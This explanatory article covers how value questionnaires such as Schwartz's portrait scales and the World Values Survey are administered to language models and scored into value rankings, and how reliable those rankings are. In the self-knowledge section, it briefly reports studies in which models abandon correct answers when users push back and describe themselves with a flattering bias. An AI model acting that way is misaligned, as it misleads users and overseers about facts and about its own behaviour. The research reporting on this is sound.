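# Value questionnaires for language models: how stated value rankings are obtained and how reliable they are

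## Values, questionnaires and the step from answers to priorities

A value questionnaire asks people how much they value goals such as success, safety, pleasure or the welfare of others. Social scientists have long used these questionnaires to compare individuals and countries. Since about 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and scored the answers much as they would score a person's. The scores, one per value, make up the model's value profile. Sorting them from highest to lowest gives its stated value ranking.

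Most of the questions, or items, come from Schwartz's value questionnaires, the World Values Survey and moral foundations questionnaires. In their review of this research, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use Schwartz's theory most often. On his questionnaires, models tend to rank universalism, benevolence, conformity and security high and power and achievement low.

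### What a value is

In *Basic Human Values*, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in people's lives. "Trans-situational" means that a value such as honesty applies at work, in sport and among strangers. "Varying in importance" means that people rank their values against one another. Most people would call both success and kindness good, but they often differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

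The theory names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Their ranking matters because pursuing one value can conflict with pursuing another. In Schwartz's example, someone intent on personal success is likely to neglect others who need help.

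An attitude, unlike a value, has a particular object. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who gave more weight to hedonism or universalism tended to agree. Because several values can be related to the same attitude, it is risky to infer a value from an attitude. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) gives the example of people who name protecting free speech as the most important goal for their country. They presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might give the same answer.

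A moral judgement classifies an intention, decision or act as right or wrong. Values are broader, and Schwartz's list of them includes hedonism and power. Someone can care a great deal about wealth, for example, without thinking that anyone has a duty to be rich.

A preference between two outcomes is narrower than a value. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about fifteen outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. One of its methods made the model choose between two described states. If a model picks the loss of memory over shutdown, the researcher learns how it ordered those two outcomes, but not which general goal, if any, lay behind the choice.

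A person's stated priorities, which a researcher gets from questionnaire answers, can differ from their enacted priorities, the order that their choices express. Suppose a man ranks self-direction and pleasure at the top of a questionnaire and tradition near the bottom, but goes to church every Sunday. By Schwartz's account, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The man's attendance is evidence of his enacted priorities, but it is not conclusive, since he may go only to please his mother. He also need not be lying on the questionnaire. Schwartz (2022) holds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action brings two cherished values into conflict.

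### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The researcher first turns an item into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompts in *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of models' values, are typical. Each contains a short message, a response to it, and a question about how similar the response is to the model's own thoughts. The model must answer with one of six phrases, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and is told that any other words will make its reply invalid.

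A model may or may not see the other items when it answers one. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, describe software that can put each item in a fresh conversation, ask the items one after another in a single conversation, or present them all at once for a single reply. Sixteen questions take sixteen calls to the model in the first two arrangements and one call in the last. When items share a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it produces the later ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that agreement between answers may then come from the model's tendency to keep the conversation coherent.

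A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In ordinary use it samples, which means it picks at random according to those probabilities. If a questionnaire allows answers from 1 to 6 and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "4" 0.3 and "6" 0.1, the software picks "5" in about six runs out of ten.

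A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 turns the three probabilities into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so it returns "5" every time even though the other answers have a combined probability of 40 per cent.

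Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature sent through OpenRouter and returns no error. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the probability of "5" depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

The next step, parsing, turns the model's output into a score. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer from a model. Some methods read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling a reply. In the example above, a researcher could then record the average, 4.8, whereas a single sampled reply would most likely be 5. Other methods restrict the model's output to the permitted answers, or let the model write freely and then have it classify its own text. The study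 simulated the survey answers of American and German respondents, and the choice of method made a large difference to how well the simulated answers matched the real ones.

Reading a model's answer from token probabilities is the older method. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), it made sense for models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that researchers could not interpret their text. Later models learned to follow instructions, but they may open a reply with "My answer is", so the probabilities of the first token need not match the option the reply then names. *My Answer is C* (2024) documented this mismatch.

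Some replies contain no answer. Hung sorted more than 11,000 replies into valid answers, hedges, deflections, refusals and malformed text. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a valid answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63.3 per cent of cases and refused in 18.4 per cent. The share of valid replies also varied with the type of prompt, from 92.3 per cent for prompts that used a verbal intensity scale to 71.9 per cent for those that requested a rate of exchange between outcomes. Even valid replies can be useless for ranking. When asked for exchange rates, Claude answered exactly zero on every item that Hung could score.

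Hung's questions were about the model's own fate, and models may refuse ordinary value questions less often. Even so, some models skip ordinary value questions much more often than people do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 value-laden questions from the European Social Survey, and the median respondent had answered all of them. People most often skipped the question about their place on a left–right scale, which 14.9 per cent left unanswered. At least one language model refused that question every time. Missing answers affect a ranking directly, because a value has no score if none of its items are answered, and a score based on fewer items if only some are.

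A person who fills in the same questionnaire can draw on memories of the life that helped shape their values. Schwartz cites evidence that people in jobs with freedom of choice come to give self-direction more importance, and that people who suffer economic hardship give more to power and security. A model has no such history. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) gave items from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated family, friends and work "very important" in its life and politics "not important at all". GPT-4o has no family or job, so its answers came from the prompt and from its training, which used a very large body of human text and then favoured replies that people rate highly.

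Researchers can test whether models nonetheless have some knowledge of themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to what they did (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's description of itself is mostly a theory of AI assistants, with a flattering bias. They tested predictions of behaviour, not ratings of values, so the result applies to value rankings only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to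 interpret "like me" in a model's reply as one would in a person's.

### Statistical terms

A Likert scale is a row of ordered answers, such as 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers usually average the numbers across several items. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which is a convention rather than an empirical finding.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Lin distinguishes three kinds. Test-retest reliability is agreement between two sittings of the same questionnaire, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded versions of it, and internal consistency is agreement among the items meant to measure one thing. Established questionnaires for people commonly reach 0.70 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency.

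Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. A reliable score can lack construct validity. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time but reveals little about how hot the water is.

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the relationship between two sets of scores follows a straight line. It equals the covariance of the two sets (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

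Spearman's correlation is computed the same way but uses ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts. For example, if one profile scores five values at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another scores the same values at 5, 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, their Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, while their Pearson correlation is about 0.76.

### From answers to priorities

The arithmetic that turns answers into a ranking is simple. Reading the ranking as a fact about the model, for instance that it puts benevolence above achievement, takes four premises:

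1. The answers repeat. If the researcher gives the same questionnaire to the same model again under the same conditions, roughly the same order of values comes out.
2. The answers do not change with irrelevant features of the prompt. Reversing the list of options, replacing numbers with letters or rephrasing an item without changing its meaning leaves the order much as it was.
3. The answers reflect the named value and not recognition of the test. A high score for benevolence comes from something in the model that deserves the name, and not from familiarity with a published questionnaire and the answers people usually give to it.
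4. The answers bear on what the model does. When a task sets benevolence against achievement, the stated order gives some indication of which one the model's choice will favour. Researchers call a failure here a value-action gap.

Lin lists similar assumptions behind using human tests on models and regards each as empirically testable. The premises are also largely independent. For example, a model that had memorised a questionnaire and its typical answers could return the same ranking every time, however the questions were worded, but that ranking would describe the questionnaire's usual results rather than the model's own values.

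The number of premises a researcher needs depends on the claim. To report what a model outputs under one fixed prompt, the researcher only needs to repeat the prompt. The claim that a model prioritises benevolence over achievement, in roughly Schwartz's sense, requires all four premises, because he defines values as guiding action. Forecasting behaviour may require fewer, because a score can predict what a model will do even if it measures something other than the value it is named after.

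## Schwartz value questionnaires and how a ranking is calculated

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his ten values from three requirements of human survival: meeting the needs of the body, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to coordinate, since people cannot interact smoothly unless they hold back impulses that would hurt or upset others. A 2012 revision of the theory divided the ten values into nineteen. The table follows the list in Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021).

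| Basic value | Goal | Values in the refined list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| (between power and security) | Keeping up one's public image | Face |
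| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
| (between tradition and benevolence) | Recognising one's own insignificance | Humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
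| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, actions taken to pursue success (achievement) often also bring authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides conflict, as when seeking novelty (stimulation) undermines old customs (tradition). Schwartz summarises the circle as two oppositions: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) against self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

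If the circular order of the values is right, anything that correlates with one value should also correlate with its neighbours, more weakly with values further away, and in the opposite direction with values on the far side. For example, in a representative sample of 5,867 Italians, Schwartz found that older people gave more importance to tradition (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and less to hedonism (−0.35). The correlations for the values in between mostly changed step by step: 0.14 for benevolence, 0.13 for universalism, −0.16 for self-direction and −0.29 for stimulation.

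Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few values as they find useful. A value's rank therefore depends partly on how many values the circle is divided into, so third out of ten is a different result from third out of nineteen. A ranking also ignores how far apart the values are on the circle. Benevolence and universalism are adjacent, so little has changed in Schwartz's terms if they swap places between two runs. A swap of benevolence and power would be a much larger change because those values are opposed. Spearman's correlation is the same for both swaps if they involve the same two ranks.

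### The value survey and the portraits

The older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks about values directly. It lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short explanation, and respondents rate the importance of each as a guiding principle in their life. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating, respondents read a list and pick their most and least important values, which anchor the other ratings.

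People with little or no schooling found this difficult, so Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item describes a person by what matters to them, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich and wants expensive things. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and the researcher infers their values from these ratings. Nothing in the portraits identifies values as the topic. The developers simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

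Respondents rate how much the person in the portrait is like them, rather than how much they are like that person. Schwartz reasoned that people who start from themselves think of many characteristics that a two-sentence portrait leaves out, and may then overlook a similarity in values. Four of the six answer options indicate some likeness and two indicate none, because people in pretests used the positive side of the scale more.

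The PVQ has three main forms:

- The 40-item form scores the ten basic values from portraits of one or two sentences.
- The 21-item form, which the European Social Survey used from 2002, has two items for each value and three for universalism.
- The 57-item form, known as the PVQ-RR, has three one-sentence items for each of the nineteen refined values. Researchers can also combine its items into scores for the original ten.

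In people, the average internal consistency of the ten values is 0.57 on the 21-item form, 0.64 on the 40-item form and 0.77 on the 57-item form. The lower figures are partly due to Schwartz deliberately choosing items that cover different sides of a value. The power items, for example, cover both wealth and authority. Test-retest reliability is better. Across the ten values, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 when Israeli students repeated the PVQ after two weeks, and from 0.62 to 0.82 when German students repeated it after six weeks.

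The finer distinctions in the 57-item form have been tested more widely than those in any other form. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the form gave reliable scores for 15 of the 19 values in a large majority of the groups. For another two values, the scores were reliable in most groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 respondents in China.

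The European Social Survey has since replaced its version. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the new 20-item form, in use from the survey's 2025–26 round. Its items are mostly one sentence long and refer to "this person" instead of "him" or "her". They warn that scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable, so anyone comparing a model with European respondents has to check which version each answered.

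### What "like you" can mean for a model

The value survey assumes that respondents have conscious, abstract values and can report them. The portraits assume only that people recognise their own values when they see them in someone else. Respondents still need a self to compare with the portrait, and in a study of a language model the researcher has to decide what that self is.

One prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asks the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its current internal state, which requires a kind of introspection, or a pretence of it. Another asks about the values "typically associated with your responses and behavior in general", which requires a summary of conduct that an outsider could in principle check. Both prompts name Schwartz's values before the first item, which reveals the topic that the portraits were designed to leave unstated.

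Models' explanations of their ratings show that they too interpret the question differently. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item form to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. For an achievement item, DeepSeek wrote that as an AI it had no "personal goals, ambitions, or the desire to impress others", in effect treating the portrait as inapplicable. Gemini also disclaimed any wish to impress, but it chose "a little like me", reasoning that having its performance judged by developers and users is somewhat similar to success. The PVQ's six-point scale has no option for "this does not apply to me", so a low achievement score can mean either that success is unimportant to the respondent or that the respondent denies being able to want it.

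In an early study, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) avoided the problem by analysing the words GPT-3.5 used instead of asking it to rate itself. They told it to "elaborate on" each of the 57 portraits five times, and did the same with the names and definitions of the values. They then counted how many words in the replies appeared in a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms. Whichever value the portraits described, words for that value were the largest group of value words in the replies, though they usually made up less than half of the total. For example, security words made up 33 per cent of the value words in replies to the portraits about personal security.

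Across all the replies to the portraits, universalism words were the most frequent (1,385) and tradition words the least (322). These counts are not a ranking of the model's values, because the model was prompted with nine universalism items from the 57-item form and only three tradition items. The dictionary also has more words for some values than for others, such as 140 for self-direction and 85 for security. Fischer and colleagues found little evidence of explicit value bias. Their study shows that GPT-3.5 could write fluently about each value, but it doesn't show which values the model would rate as like its own.

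### From prompt to ranking

A typical administration of the PVQ to a model goes like this:

1. **Choose the pronouns.** The older forms come in male and female versions, and a model has no sex to match. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used each version in half of their runs. Others write "they" or "this person".
2. **Ask for numbers only.** The prompt explains the scale and tells the model to return a number without giving reasons, or a list that pairs each item with a number. This makes the reply easy for software to read, but it also hides differences like the one between DeepSeek and Gemini.
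3. **Present the items.** The items can go in singly or together. Rozen and colleagues sent all 57 at once.
4. **Shuffle.** If the items share a conversation, a new random order for each run prevents one item from always following the same neighbour. The software must keep track of which number belongs to which item.
5. **Check the direction of the scale.** In the 21-item form as documented by GESIS, a German social science institute, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 "not like me at all". The researcher has to subtract each answer from 7 so that high numbers mean high importance. Forgetting this turns the ranking upside down.
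6. **Average, centre and rank.** The mean of the items for a value is its raw score. Subtracting the respondent's mean over all items gives the centred score, and sorting the scores gives the ranking.

The centred score for value *v* is *m*ᵥ − *M*, where *m*ᵥ is the mean answer to the items for that value and *M* is the mean answer to every item in the questionnaire. A positive score means the respondent rated the value above their own average.

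The table below shows an example with invented numbers. Two imaginary models answer a questionnaire with only four values and three items per value.

| Value | Model A: answers | Mean | Centred | Model B: answers | Mean | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 0.92 | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 0.92 |
| Self-direction | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | 0.58 | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | 0.58 |
| Security | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 0.58 | 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | 0.58 |
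| Power | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | −2.08 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | −2.08 |
| All items | | 3.75 | | | 4.75 | |

Model B answers every item one point higher than model A. B's raw mean for power is therefore higher (2.67 against 1.67), but so are its means for all the other values. Centring removes the extra point and leaves the two profiles identical. ChatGPT showed a similar tendency in Segerer's study, where it gave the highest average ratings of the three models in all four groups of values.

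Centring subtracts the same number from each value's score, so it does not change the order of values within one sitting. A researcher who wants only one model's ranking could skip it. It matters when comparing models with each other or with people. GESIS recommends it for these comparisons, reasoning that the relative importance of opposing values underlies attitudes and behaviour.

Centring cannot correct every response habit. Suppose a third model has the same leanings as A but adds two points wherever the scale allows. Every 4 and every 5 becomes a 6, so benevolence, self-direction and security all get a mean of 6, and their order is lost. Centring also doesn't remove differences in spread. If one model uses the whole scale and another uses only the answers from 3 to 5, the first will have more extreme centred scores. Schwartz treats such differences in people as real, a sign that some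 discriminate more among their values than others do. In a model, a narrow spread might instead reflect a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

### Ties

Ties like the one between self-direction and security in the example are to be expected, because each value has few possible scores. Three answers from 1 to 6 add up to a total between 3 and 18, so a value with three items can have only sixteen different means. The 57-item form measures nineteen values with three items each, so every completed questionnaire must contain at least one tie. A model that uses only the answers 4, 5 and 6 can produce only seven different means. The new 20-item form is even coarser if researchers use it to score nineteen values, since eighteen of them then depend on one item each and have only six possible scores.

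Small changes in the answers have large effects on rank under these conditions. If model A changed one of its security answers from 4 to 5, security would rise from a tie for second place to a tie for first. Researchers usually give tied values the average of the places they occupy, so the two values originally tied for second would each be ranked 2.5. Breaking ties by list order would imply a preference that the answers don't support.

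Repeating the questionnaire helps to break ties if the model's answers vary. Over ten runs, each three-item value has thirty answers, so exact ties become rare, though adjacent ranks may then be separated by only 0.03 points. If the model gives the same answers every time, the ties remain. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case with a different instrument, which rates six dimensions from 0 to 10. Four models gave 10 to five of the dimensions and 0 to the sixth on every trial, so their rankings had only two places.

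### An early comparison with people

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) gave the 57-item form to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each model completed it ten times, in separate browser tabs and with default settings. These models are long out of date, but the study is a useful example because it carried out nearly every step above and then compared the results with a very large human sample.

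The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have "a certain personality style" and asked how well each statement matched the personality the creators wanted. The researchers describe this as anthropomorphising the model to get an answer. A model could answer well by drawing on what its developer had published about its intended character, so the scores are at least partly a description of the creators' intentions rather than of the model itself. Ten more runs with a slightly reworded prompt gave highly consistent results, but that prompt made essentially the same request.

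The reliability figures look strong. Internal consistency, measured with Cronbach's alpha, ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. The researchers also split each model's runs into two halves and compared the average answers. Agreement was 0.85 on one standard measure and 0.73 on another (1 is perfect on both).

The alphas show that the items for each value varied together across this set of models, but they are weaker evidence that any one model answered consistently, because the published table pools forty completions from four models. If one model always rates all the stimulation items higher than another does, alpha is high even when the answers within each model vary at random.

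Checks on the structure gave mixed results. In a separate test of whether the items for each value belong together, the statistical model for benevolence produced no solution, and the one for universalism missed the researchers' threshold for good fit. The correlation between benevolence and conformity was −0.55. The study counts this among the results that resemble Schwartz's theory, but the two values are close together on his circle, so they should not conflict so strongly.

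Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared each model with the median of 49 cultural groups, using centred scores from 53,472 people. All four models scored higher than the median group on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face. Three of the four scored higher on self-direction. The models' scores for benevolence and conformity differed from one another.

The researchers also gave the models two dilemmas from mental health care, one setting universalism against power and the other setting self-direction against tradition. All 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction, as the profiles would suggest. But because the models all made the same choices every time, the test could not show that differences between models' profiles predict differences in their choices.

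### What newer models rank high and low

More recent rankings are very similar at the top and bottom. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports similarity scores on the ten values for six models: GPT-5.6, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and two versions of DeepSeek. Under its neutral prompts, benevolence, universalism and security were the top three values for every model, while hedonism ranked ninth and power last. Security ranked first for the two GPT models, and benevolence ranked first for the other four.

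The order within the top three is much less secure. GPT-5.2 scored 1.90 on universalism and 1.87 on benevolence, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 2.02 on benevolence and 1.99 on universalism. For a value with thirty answers, changing one answer by one point would shift the score by about as much as these gaps. The scores also do not seem to be centred in Schwartz's way, because Gemini 3 scored above zero on all ten values under another set of prompts, and a respondent's values cannot all be above their own average. This does not affect the order of values under one kind of prompt, but it makes the size of the scores a poor basis for comparison with other studies.

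*Value Portrait*, which uses realistic messages and replies in place of Schwartz's portraits, found a similar pattern in a larger set of models. Most of the 44 models gave priority to benevolence, security and self-direction. The larger models' scores varied more from value to value. The smaller models gave all the values similar scores, so their rankings probably depend more on small differences in score.

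In Segerer's three models, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for benevolence and universalism items as for items on openness to change. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two models did, but the size of the difference was very uncertain, with a range from almost none to enormous. Segerer links the result to the collectivist culture reflected in Chinese training data, but also suggests that DeepSeek's designers may have wanted a more deferential chatbot. A comparison with only one Chinese model cannot show which explanation is right, and DeepSeek's output describing itself as having no ambitions fits the second at least as well as the first.

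The high rank of security in recent models is compatible with the 2023 finding that three of the four models gave it less importance than people did. The 2023 finding compares models with a human median, so a model can rank security third among its own values and still give it less weight than most people do.

Parts of the models' order also match common human opinion. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, people in 29 countries rated the portrait of someone who wants everyone treated equally 4.97 out of 6 on average, and the portrait of someone who wants to be rich 3.10, according to GESIS. The models' low ranking of hedonism is more distinctive. Israeli students in one of Schwartz's studies ranked hedonism fourth of the ten values, behind benevolence, self-direction and security, and ranked tradition last, below even power.

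## World Values Survey items

The World Values Survey asks people about religion, family, politics, work and morality. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and it has since reached more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. It runs in waves that last several years. The studies of language models below all draw on the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The eighth began in January 2024 and is planned to cover more than 80 countries, according to a call for new investigators (World Values Survey, 2025).

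The questions come in several formats:

- **Importance ratings.** Respondents rate how important friends, work, religion and other parts of life are to them, from "very important" to "not at all important".
- **Agreement scales.** One item asks whether employers should favour nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce.
- **Justifiability scales.** Respondents place abortion or homosexuality between 1 (never justifiable) and 10 (always justifiable).
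- **Forced choices.** Respondents decide whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be careful, or pick the most important goal for their country from a short list.

### Why the items give no ranking by themselves

Inglehart and his colleagues built the World Values Survey to compare societies with each other and over time. Its stated goal is to find out how values, whether stable or changing, affect the development of countries. For these comparisons, an item only has to mean the same thing to everyone who answers it and doesn't have to be comparable with the other items.

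Ranking one respondent's values requires comparing their answers across items, but a 7 out of 10 for the justifiability of abortion can't be ranked against "rather important" for friends. Many items also ask about things other than goals, such as how happy people are or whether they would sign a petition.

The importance ratings share a scale, so a researcher can rank them. But the items rated are parts of life, and people care about the same part for different reasons. GPT-4o's rating of work as "very important" is compatible with valuing achievement, security or the welfare of others.

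The best-known summary of the survey, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, plots countries on two scores, so it isn't a ranking either. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scores are derived from ten indicators by factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions in many answers. One score runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores.

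Researchers can also place a language model on the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) converts a model's answer probabilities to the original range of each indicator, such as 1–2 for trust, 1–4 for happiness and 1–10 for the importance of God. There is no good way to turn the resulting pair of coordinates into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values. Dobewall and Rudnev's *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz’s and Inglehart’s Value Theories* (2014) found that one of Schwartz's dimensions for comparing cultures runs diagonally across the map, and that Inglehart's items don't cover some of Schwartz's values at all.

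### Comparing a model with countries

Researchers stay closest to the survey's purpose when they treat the model as one more population. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They gave the questions to a model made by Anthropic, their employer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer option. They then compared these probabilities with the share of people in each country who chose each option.

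The similarity between model *m* and country *c* over *n* questions is

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − D(P_m(q), P_c(q))]

where P_m(q) and P_c(q) are the two sets of answer shares for question *q*, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute D, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average (by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), takes the mean of the two results and then its square root. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

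One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose it. If all the other respondents chose democracy, the similarity between the model's answer and the respondents' answers to this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia.

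Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues attribute this mainly to English training data and North American raters. They also warn that the surveys were not designed for language models and so have limited construct validity for them.

Their measure ignores the order of the answer options. Suppose everyone in a country picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second and a model that always picks the fourth both get a similarity of 0. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. The model that picks the second option then gets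 a similarity of 0.67, and the one that picks the fourth still gets 0.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models on 144 opinion questions from 66 countries, and GPT-5 had the highest average similarity (0.86). The geographical pattern had changed little. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786).

A high score can also mean that a country's answers are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues used the average human answers as a benchmark and found that they matched Chile's answers better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did, so the model's high score for Chile is not evidence that it resembles Chile in particular.

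None of this yields a stated value ranking. Two models can be equally similar to the United States while disagreeing with Americans about different things, and a similarity score doesn't show where each model disagrees.

### Turning the items into uniform statements

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) handles the mixture of formats by rewriting the answers to 253 questions as first-person sentences. For example, the answer "very secure" to a question about how secure people feel becomes "I feel very secure these days". The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, has a fine-grained version with 929 statements and a coarser version with 567, which groups answers that lean the same way. It represents each of the 93,279 respondents by about 242 statements.

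The researchers used the lists to test whether models can predict the rest of a person's answers from some of them. Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o picked the right coarse statement 63.5 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide did slightly better, at 65.0 per cent. A simple statistical method that looked up the respondents with the most similar answers reached 73.7 per cent, so the lists contained information that GPT-4o did not use.

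Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without giving it any information about the person, and it scored 54.8 per cent, against 45.4 per cent for random choice. They take this as a sign that the model has systematic preferences among the statements. But the task was to predict someone else's answers, so GPT-4o may equally have been predicting what most people would choose.

The rewritten items are easier to administer, but they still cover the survey's topics, such as migration, corruption and religion. Someone still has to decide what agreement with each statement indicates about a value such as benevolence or power.

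### Scoring the items for Schwartz's values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made that decision for 242 items from wave 7. Their study is by far the largest of this kind, comparing 106 models (23 closed and 83 open) with about 95,000 human respondents.

Each model answered every item under 625 prompt backgrounds. Each background described a situation with one of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). This makes roughly 150,000 queries per model, which are not repeated runs of the same questionnaire because the situation varies.

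The scoring worked as follows:

1. Five language models read each item and named the Schwartz values it touches. A majority vote settled the labels.
2. Each item received a weight for each of the ten values: +1 if it counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is unrelated.
3. The researchers converted answers to numbers between 0 and 1. For the importance of friends, the four options became 1.00, 0.66, 0.33 and 0.
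4. They multiplied each item's expected answer by its weight and combined the results into ten scores.

In symbols, a model's score for value *k* is

v_k = Σ_q w_qk Σ_a P(a | q) s(a)

where w_qk is the weight of item *q* for value *k*, P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and s(a) is the number assigned to that answer. The formula for people is slightly different. It averages the items for a value instead of adding them up, and it contains no negative weights. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, but the article doesn't list the weights item by item or explain how the two formulas fit together.

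On these scores, the models are close to each other and far from most people. The average distance from the global human mean was 0.527 for people, 0.752 for open models and 0.984 for closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest away, at 1.505. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and conclude that models have an intrinsic value system that is narrower and more idealised than that of any human population.

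The distance between models and people is probably real, at least as a difference in answers. The narrow spread of a model's answers is harder to interpret. A model is one respondent answering in different situations, so we would expect it to vary less than the thousands of people surveyed in a country. The scoring also replaces a model's individual answers with their expected value, which reduces variation that remains in the human data.

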